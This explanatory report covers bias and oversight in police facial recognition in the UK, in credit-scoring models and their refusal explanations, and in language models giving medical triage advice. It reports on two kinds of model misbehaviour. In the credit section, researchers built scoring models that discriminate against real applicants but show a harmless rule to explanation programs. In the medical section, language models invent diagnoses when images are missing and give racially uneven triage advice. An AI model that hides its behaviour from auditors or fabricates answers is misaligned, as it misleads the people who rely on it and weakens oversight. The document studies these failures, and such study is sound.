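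The most widely quoted comparison is the least stable. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. At the 0.8 setting, the rate for White women was 0.1%, or about one false positive in roughly 800 searches, so one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.7, where there were many more false positives, the rate for Black women was about five times the rate for White women. Chance does not explain the gap at 0.8, but the test can't measure its size precisely.

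Two test conditions probably made the software look better than it is in use. Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well posed, while CCTV pictures often are not. The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, which holds many more strangers who might resemble a suspect. If each photograph added the same independent chance of a false positive, the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% in a database of 19 million. That assumption is too simple, because some faces produce false positives and others do not, but the laboratory's rates still cannot be applied directly to the real database.

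### Who appears on the list

The mix of suspects also affects who is at risk, so the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. It then recorded who came first on the list when the suspect was not in the database. The arrest shares in this table are calculated from the figures it used.

| | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
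|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With a threshold of 0.7, Asian and Black people made up 18% of the suspects but 56% of the people wrongly placed first. The threshold made the imbalance worse, but it reduced the number of false candidates in every group. Without a threshold, all of 1,000 such searches would return a false candidate, about 40 of them Black women and 470 White men. At 0.7, about 130 would, with roughly 12 Black women and 38 White men in first place. A force that cared only about equal shares would use no threshold and would put far more innocent people on its lists.

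These shares also depend on the test database, which held equal numbers from all six groups. If White men are as common in the real database as among people arrested, they would make up a larger share of the false candidates than the table shows. The laboratory concludes from its examples that the mix of suspects can affect fairness more than the software's bias does.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

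Signs of the problem appeared before 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests after a 2021 update found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. They report that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

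The council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey saw, state that the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use.

The police had reasons to prefer the lower setting. If the software leaves out a correct match, the investigator has nothing to check and a dangerous offender may go unidentified, whereas the operator or investigating officer should rule out a wrong candidate. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

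Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its racial and gender biases, and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time.

The fall from 56% to 14% counts possible matches, not correct ones, so it does not settle the argument. Of every 100 searches, 42 lost their leads. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 removed only 8% of correct matches. If police pictures gave similar results to the volunteers' photographs, at most about 5 of the 42 searches would have lost the right person, and the leads lost in the others would all have been false. Poorer pictures give lower scores, so the real loss of correct matches was probably larger. Police could have measured it by repeating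 searches from solved cases, where they knew the offender, at both thresholds.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower achieved that. At 0.8 and every lower threshold tested, false positives were much more common for Black and Asian volunteers than for White ones, though the Home Office describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

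The secrecy extended to oversight bodies. A deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold forces to account locally, had seen no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

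### Officers as the safeguard

The argument for the lower threshold assumes that officers will reject candidates who are not the suspect. This is hard because the software picks the people who look most like the suspect from millions of photographs. Experiments on automation bias, discussed later, give another reason to doubt that officers will do it.

In January 2026 Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Biometric Update. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, so the human check also failed. The force admitted in a letter to Choudhury that bias in the technology might have contributed. He is claiming damages from both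 forces.

After the laboratory's results became public, the Home Office relied on these checks and said police had reissued the training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the searches. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published their report that November.

HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls retrospective facial recognition a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it properly. It helps them identify suspects and missing or dead people, and reduces the need to circulate pictures in public appeals. But some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small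 number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

A Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, published at the same time, suggests that training is weak. Biometric Update reports that nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third of officers wrongly thought that a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identity, or were unsure. The respondents made up only 13% of eligible users and may not be typical.

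National rules also require forces to audit 1% of their search records. The NPCC's figures, which LBC quotes from the inspection report, were:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or incomplete information | 22 |

The rows add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 of the 43 could show that they had done at least the required checks. Police were making more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, but forces lacked the records to evaluate what the searches contributed to investigations and could not clearly show that they had improved performance.

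The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Because the records were so poor, their failure to find a link is weak evidence that there was none. Even good records would rarely show whether bias caused a particular wrongful arrest, since people from every group can resemble a stranger. To detect an effect of bias, forces would have to record false matches and wrongful arrests by ethnicity, sex and age, along with the number of searches for each group.

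Inspectors found that custody photographs which forces should have deleted under existing rules were still available for searches, which put some people at risk who should no longer have been in the database. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which puts the number of unlawfully held images in the millions, wants limits like those on DNA and fingerprints. It also objects that police keep using an algorithm they know to be biased. The inspectors found real uses for the searches, but they also found that the safeguards police rely on to justify the lower threshold are often missing.

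### The data regulator's audits

By August 2026 the ICO had audited facial recognition at five police forces. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* describes the results as mixed. Forces generally had a documented lawful basis for their work, but compliance was inconsistent. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. The recommendations included standards for image quality, full logs of searches and regular accuracy checks.

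Retrospective searches did worse than live recognition, although live cameras are more controversial. The regulator gave Greater Manchester Police's retrospective work a "limited" assurance rating because the force had no policy for searching the national database and no defined roles for the staff involved.

Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that an audit of the Metropolitan Police by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) made 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches. All three urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches. The force's data protection officer appeared detached from the oversight of this work. The ICO still gave an overall rating of "reasonable".

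These audits checked policies, records, training and responsibilities. A force can pass on all four while using software that lists Black women more often than White women, so a good rating cannot replace the kind of test the laboratory ran.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought new software from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the same 401 volunteers stood in for suspects. The software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. These scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.

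Outside that range, accuracy differed between demographic groups. At a threshold where the overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for White women. At a much stricter threshold, where the overall correct match rate was 95%, the rate was 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men.

The old and new software are easiest to compare at similar overall false positive rates. At an overall rate of 2.7%, the older Cognitec software had a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At an overall rate of 2%, the newer Idemia software had rates of 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, a much smaller gap but still a gap.

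A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is correct for thresholds in the error-free range, but a non-significant result from a test with 60 Black women is weak evidence that there is no bias. The comparison by ethnicity and gender did not reach statistical significance even though it included rates of 9.1% and 3.2%. If none of 60 women produces a false positive, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to one.

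The laboratory also identified the error-free range from the same searches it used to report perfect performance. The most similar photograph of a different person will often score higher in a database of 19 million photographs than in one of 180,000, and a correct match will often score lower when the CCTV picture is blurred. The scores for correct and false matches may then overlap, and police would again have to choose between missed suspects and false candidates. The laboratory warns that image quality may require a different threshold. A trial on real cases, in which police did not act on the new results, would show whether the error-free range holds.

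Police were still using the Cognitec algorithm when the inspectorate reported. In December 2025 the Home Office expected its replacement to enter service in 2026, but by November 2026 it planned to make the new algorithm available in 2027. The inspectorate wants a national system, with mandatory training, by December 2027.

### The proposed law

No single statute governs police facial recognition in the UK. The government promised new safeguards and an independent regulator in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, and plans to put the rules into a Police Reform Bill. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that forces would have to show evidence from independent testing that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race, and that the regulator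 could pause its use. The regulator would also be consulted on a code of practice.

The power to pause could matter more than the testing requirement. Police already had an independent test of the Cognitec software in 2024 that found the bias, but no one outside policing and the Home Office both knew the result and could object when police lowered the threshold. A testing rule would have changed little unless it applied to the threshold in use and required forces to tell the regulator about any change to it.

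The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer volunteers. Cognitec's software would have met it for false positives at a match threshold of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White volunteers. A stricter law could set a maximum false positive rate for each group and require enough volunteers to show that the software stays below it.

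Simon Randall, chief executive of the video privacy company Pimloc, told Biometric Update that the government had not yet explained who could access the data, how they could reuse it and how long they could keep it. The inspectorate recommended that by June 2027 the Home Office consider new legislation and require a statutory code of practice for retrospective searches.

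## Credit scoring and the duty to explain a refusal

A US lender that turns down a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. The European Union also gives people a right to an explanation when an automated credit score determines the outcome of their application. To comply, a lender has to be able to find out why its model gave someone a low score. It can work this out from the formula if the model is simple, but for a complex model it has to run a second program, which can give different reasons for the same refusal depending on how the lender sets it up.

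### A refusal on a scorecard

A traditional scorecard is a logistic regression, like Epic's first sepsis model. It estimates the odds that an applicant will repay:

log(odds of repaying) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each w is a weight the lender has fitted to past loans. Lenders usually convert the terms into points. In this invented example, every 20 points double the odds of repayment, and the lender approves anyone with at least 200 points, which means odds of 10 to 1. The applicant has 155, so her odds are about 2.1 to 1, a default risk of 32%.

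| | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 50 | 56 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 44 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 43 | 42 |
| Income compared with repayments | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 155 | 203 | 234 |

The lender can see exactly where the 155 points came from but must still choose which factors to call the principal reasons. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rules on refusals, accepts two methods. A lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and name the factors on which she falls furthest short. By the first method, her top two reasons are card balances (20 points short) and length of credit history (18). By the second, they are missed payments (30)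 and card balances (26).

Both lists are accurate, but only the second shows that missed payments counted against her. Neither shows how much she would have to improve. If she had an average record of missed payments and nothing else changed, she would score 185 and the lender would refuse her again.

### The same refusal from boosted trees

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a boosted-tree model, like Epic's second sepsis model. The training program fits each new decision tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. One input may appear in hundreds of trees, and its effect can depend on the other inputs, so the lender has no column of points to compare.

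Many developers use Shapley values instead. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In credit scoring, the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a baseline, such as a typical applicant. A program starts with the baseline's facts and replaces them with the applicant's one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. It does this in every possible order and takes the average:

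Shapley value of input i = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs the program has already replaced, and v(S) is the model's prediction at that point. Suppose a model with only two inputs predicts these default risks, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%:

| | Low card balances | High card balances |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 5% | 10% |
| Missed payments | 15% | 40% |

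The applicant has high balances and missed payments, so her risk is 40%. A typical applicant has neither and a risk of 5%, so the program must divide the 35-point difference between the two factors. If it changes the balances first, they add 5 points and the missed payments then add 30. If it changes the missed payments first, they add 10 points and the balances then add 25. On average, balances add 15 points and missed payments add 20, so the lender would name missed payments first.

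Now suppose the lender compares her with people it only just approved, who have missed payments but low balances, and a risk of 15%. She has missed payments too, so these get a value of zero, and her high balances get all 25 points. The main reason has changed, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. A notice based on this baseline would also leave out her missed payments, even though without them her risk would have been 10% and she would have got the loan.

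Programs usually average over a sample of people instead of using one baseline person, but someone still has to choose who goes into the sample. Programs also need shortcuts, since 20 inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

### Inputs that overlap

Lenders often hold facts about an applicant that are nearly redundant. Suppose everyone who pays a credit card late also pays a phone bill late, and the model uses only the credit card record. A quarter of applicants pay their card late and have a predicted risk of 30%. The others have a predicted risk of 10%, so the average is 15%, and an explanation of a late payer's score has to account for the 15 percentage points above that average.

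Calculating the Shapley values requires a prediction for an applicant when the only known fact is that she pays her phone bill late. One version of the calculation fills in whether she pays her card late by drawing at random from all applicants. The prediction stays at 15%, and the card gets all 15 points. Another version draws only from applicants who also pay their phone bill late. They all pay their cards late too, so the prediction rises to 30%, and the card and the phone bill get 7.5 points each.

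The second version can name a factor that had no effect on the score, but the CFPB's commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors the lender actually scored. The first version avoids this, but it requires the model to score people who pay one bill late and the other on time. If the training data contain no such people, a model that uses both facts may score them arbitrarily.

Overlap between inputs affects simple models too. If the scorecard recorded missed payments as three similar inputs, the applicant's 30-point shortfall might become three shortfalls of 10. Missed payments would then rank below card balances and credit history instead of first. The lender can prevent this by adding related inputs together before ranking them.

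### Readable models or proven results

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions to stop using models that need post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that interpretable models usually match complex ones in accuracy on data with meaningful columns, such as income and debts. She also argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes misstate the model, because a lender could use an explanation that always agreed with the model in its place.

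Rudin's example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score. FICO supplied data on home equity credit lines and asked teams to build a complex model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which combines related facts into sub-scores and then combines the sub-scores. The team reported that it was about as accurate as the complex models.

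Rudin's second objection applies only partly to Shapley values, because they always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. But they can still mislead. In the example above, high balances alone add 5 points to the risk and missed payments alone add 10, while the other 20 points arise only when someone has both. The Shapley values of 15 and 20 split those 20 points evenly, so the applicant cannot tell from them that fixing either problem would have been enough.

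A lender could also deliberately mislead an explanation program. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated when they scored real people but used a harmless rule for the artificial records that such programs create. The programs often listed the input used in the harmless rule as the main reason for a decision. A validator who compared decisions on real records would find the discrimination, but a refused applicant does not have those records.

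Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have often adopted ineffective treatments because the theories behind them were plausible. London concludes that a model's carefully tested accuracy matters more than whether people can see how it works, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate model.

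London's standard is harder to meet in lending because a lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a medical trial follows everyone who takes part. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting some extra defaults. But proving that its decisions are accurate would still not give refused applicants the reasons that the law requires.

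### One lender's 20,000 applications

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared simple and complex models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. About 15% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. The study measured accuracy by AUC and fairness mainly by the disparate-impact ratio:

disparate-impact ratio = approval rate in the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate in the comparison group

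A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The last column of this table shows what each ratio would mean if the lender approved 60% of the comparison group.

| | AUC | Ratio | Approvals in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35% |
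| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 | 51% |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50% |

Amsterdam used reweighing on its welfare model. Adversarial debiasing removes information about the applicant's group during training, as DANN did for the chest X-ray models. The abstract does not specify which model Alcarva reweighed, so the final AUC could be about 0.78 or 0.72.

The results count against the simplest form of Rudin's first claim, since the neural network was 5.8 points better than logistic regression, a formula that people can read. If Alcarva tested the models on a fifth of the applications, with about 600 defaults, each AUC would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But other interpretable models can be more accurate than logistic regression. Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine, for example, can learn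 that risk rises steeply above a certain level of debt, which a plain logistic regression can't do unless its developer divides debt into bands. A model of that kind might close much of the gap, so comparing it with the neural network would be a better test of Rudin's claim.

The logistic regression benchmark had a Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, of 0.162. This is worse than the 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129 that a model would score by giving everyone the average risk of 15.2%. Unless defaults were much more common in the test data, the benchmark's predicted risks were therefore poorly calibrated, although it ranked applicants fairly well. Training on a sample with extra defaults may have caused this by raising all the predicted risks. A lender can correct that error without changing the ranking, so it does not explain the difference in AUC.

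The simple model was readable but still unfair. Its ratio was 0.67 even though Alcarva had excluded sensitive traits, presumably because other inputs were correlated with them, as in Amsterdam. The more accurate model had a worse ratio, so proof of its overall accuracy would not have shown that it worked well for the disadvantaged group. A lender has to measure approvals and errors by group, whichever side of the argument it takes.

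A low ratio does not prove discrimination. In a discussion paper, the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR (2026) distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and treats discrimination as a judgement that depends on norms and context. Approval rates can differ between groups because incomes and debts differ. Alcarva also reports an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165 for the logistic regression, meaning that among people who would repay, the approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group. Different repayment rates alone therefore do not explain the whole disparity, although a single threshold can produce such a gap when risk is distributed differently within each group.

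Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. The figures support this for one lender's past applications. They come from an unreviewed July 2026 preprint, though the journal *Risks* has since published a reviewed version. The corrected models have not been tested on new applicants, and in Amsterdam a correction that worked on old records failed in live use.

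### What a refusal notice reveals

US lenders have 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a decision. A refusal must include the specific reasons or a notice of the right to receive them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

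The CFPB's commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must name any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender that buys a score from a credit bureau cannot simply pass on the factors that lowered the score, because these may not be the reasons for the lender's own decision.

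In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance on complex algorithms, which said that a lender cannot justify breaking the rules because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on sample forms for lenders' notices. Regulation B did not change. It still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models, but lenders no longer have current guidance on how it applies to such models.

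An applicant can use a refusal notice to find a factual mistake, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, or to learn that the lender considered something unexpected, but not to check the model itself. A thousand refused applicants could each receive accurate reasons while the lender approved one group at 58% of the rate of another, because that pattern appears only when someone compares outcomes across the groups.

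### Fair-lending law after July 2026

Liability for disparate impact gave US lenders a reason to make that comparison. Under this doctrine, a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* removed the doctrine from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The new commentary, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, makes an exception for neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait, if they were designed or applied with the intent to favour or harm people because of that trait.

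Under the new rule, a ratio of 0.58 would not by itself violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It could still prompt an investigator to look for an intentional proxy, but the CFPB no longer uses disparate impact in its supervision. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Such evidence will be rare when a training program has selected the model's weights and nobody at the lender chose to disadvantage anyone.

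The CFPB argues that the Act does not mention disparate impact or include language about effects like that in other laws. Its opponents reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the Supreme Court read the same words as covering effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employment case. Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on 27 May 2026. Both companies help lenders test models for bias, so they have relevant expertise but also a commercial interest in the outcome.

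The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the parties will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, and that lenders must follow the revised rule unless the court sets it aside. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second lawsuit in October 2026.

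Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and lawyers writing for Mondaq advise them not to abandon their tests for it. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a reason under federal law to compare groups. For car loans and credit cards, the legal pressure to do so now depends largely on the state.

### What a bank's validators can find

A bank's own validators can compare all of its decisions. In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance describes validation as examining a model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough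 to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

The guidance suggests that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the models' underlying theory. A validator could train a readable model on the same applicants to see how much accuracy the boosted trees add. The validator could also compute the reasons for every refusal with both comparison groups and count how often the main reason changes. If correcting the first reason hardly ever lowers the predicted risk, the notices are of little use to applicants.

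Comparing predicted and actual defaults would reveal calibration errors like the one in Alcarva's benchmark. If the bank has reliable data on group membership, validators can repeat the comparison for each group. But the outcomes of refused applicants are unknown, so a model that is too strict with one group is harder to detect than one that is too lenient.

Banks often buy models from vendors, who may withhold the code, data or method. SR 26-2 still advises a bank to learn how the vendor designed and developed the model and how well it performs, and to keep checking its results. Even without those details, a bank can compare the model's scores with outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis alert.

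Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from SR 26-2, though regulators can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consulting firm Management Solutions (2026) notes that the 2011 version set no size threshold and addressed all banking organisations under two of the three regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and does not apply to lenders that are not banks.

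It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank may lose very little by refusing good borrowers in a small group, so validators who follow the definition closely have little reason to look for the problem. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

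### Two EU rulings on automated credit decisions

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract or a law authorises it. The first of two important rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because each lender decided for itself.

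The court rejected this argument in December 2023. According to the National Law Review, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when entering, refusing or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refuse applicants with low scores. If SCHUFA had won, lenders would have had to explain scores whose workings only the agency knew. However, the ruling leaves room for dispute about lenders that use a score as one factor among several, and applicants may not be able to tell how strongly a lender relied on the score.

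The second ruling, in February 2025, settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company. The court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

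The judgment requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it applied to the customer's data. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. The applicant in the boosted-tree example would learn that she would have got the loan with either low balances or no missed payments. This explanation is more useful to her than a ranked list of reasons, and the lender can produce it by changing her record and rerunning the model, without choosing a baseline. But it is a reliable guide to a new application only if the lender still uses the same model and threshold.

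A company that considers some of this information a trade secret cannot simply withhold it. MLex (2025) reports that the company must inform a data protection authority or court, which then balances the interests of both sides. The authority or court may therefore see details that the applicant does not.

Neither ruling entitles an applicant to the model's approval or error rates by group. A lender can calculate these only if it knows each applicant's group, and data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that since July 2026 an EU regulation has allowed such use when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and that the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027. Lenders must pseudonymise the data, restrict access to it, record their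 reasons for using it and delete it after the test. An auditor who wants to repeat the test may therefore have to collect the data again.

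## Language models that advise on patients

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, accepts any text and writes text in reply. This makes it harder to define what to test than with a bank's credit model, which takes a fixed set of facts and returns one number. Developers train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word, then adjust it to give helpful answers. Patients now ask such models whether to see a doctor about a symptom, and hospitals are piloting them for triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care.

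### No fixed task

A chest X-ray classifier needs an X-ray to produce a result, but a language model can offer a diagnosis without one. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes how Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked popular language models about medical images that he had deliberately left out. In 18% of cases, the models made up a diagnosis from the person's age, gender and race. When the question was about a chest X-ray, OpenAI's GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a fairly rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients. A validator who tests only complete records would miss this failure, and nobody can list every incomplete or confused message that users might send.

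Developers often report how many medical exam questions a model answers correctly. This score averages over questions, so it doesn't show how the model treats older patients or people who write poor English. It may also overstate what the model knows. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell substantially when researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers".

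Even on questions about one type of illness, models can do worse in high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three recent models. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of all answers but 8% of answers to high-risk questions. The figures were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model can't recommend too little urgency when the right advice is to stay at home.

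### Changing one detail

Testers can still learn a lot by giving a model two versions of a case that differ in one detail. They don't need to know the right answer to see whether the model's answers differ, so they can run thousands of these tests without waiting for patients' outcomes.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The largest shift was in mental health assessments, which the models recommended about six to seven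 times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. One described a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty, urinated often and felt sick but could take sips of water. Blood tests showed a pH of 7.3, glucose of 320 mg/dl and bicarbonate of 18 mEq/l. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that is always an emergency.

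The researchers wrote 16 versions of the case. They varied the patient's race (Black or White) and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. Each combination appeared once, so every version about a White patient had a matching version that differed only in race. The symptoms and blood results were the same in every version. ChatGPT Health sent seven of the eight White patients to the emergency department but only four of the eight Black patients. It advised the other five patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

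Those five answers were wrong whatever caused them, because race does not change what the blood results mean. But the test does not prove that race was the cause. If the tool would have underestimated five of the 16 versions regardless of race, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The researchers also picked out this case as an illustration. Across all the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, the tool recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients (19 answers) and 14.3% of White patients (16 answers), and the ketoacidosis case accounts for the entire difference.

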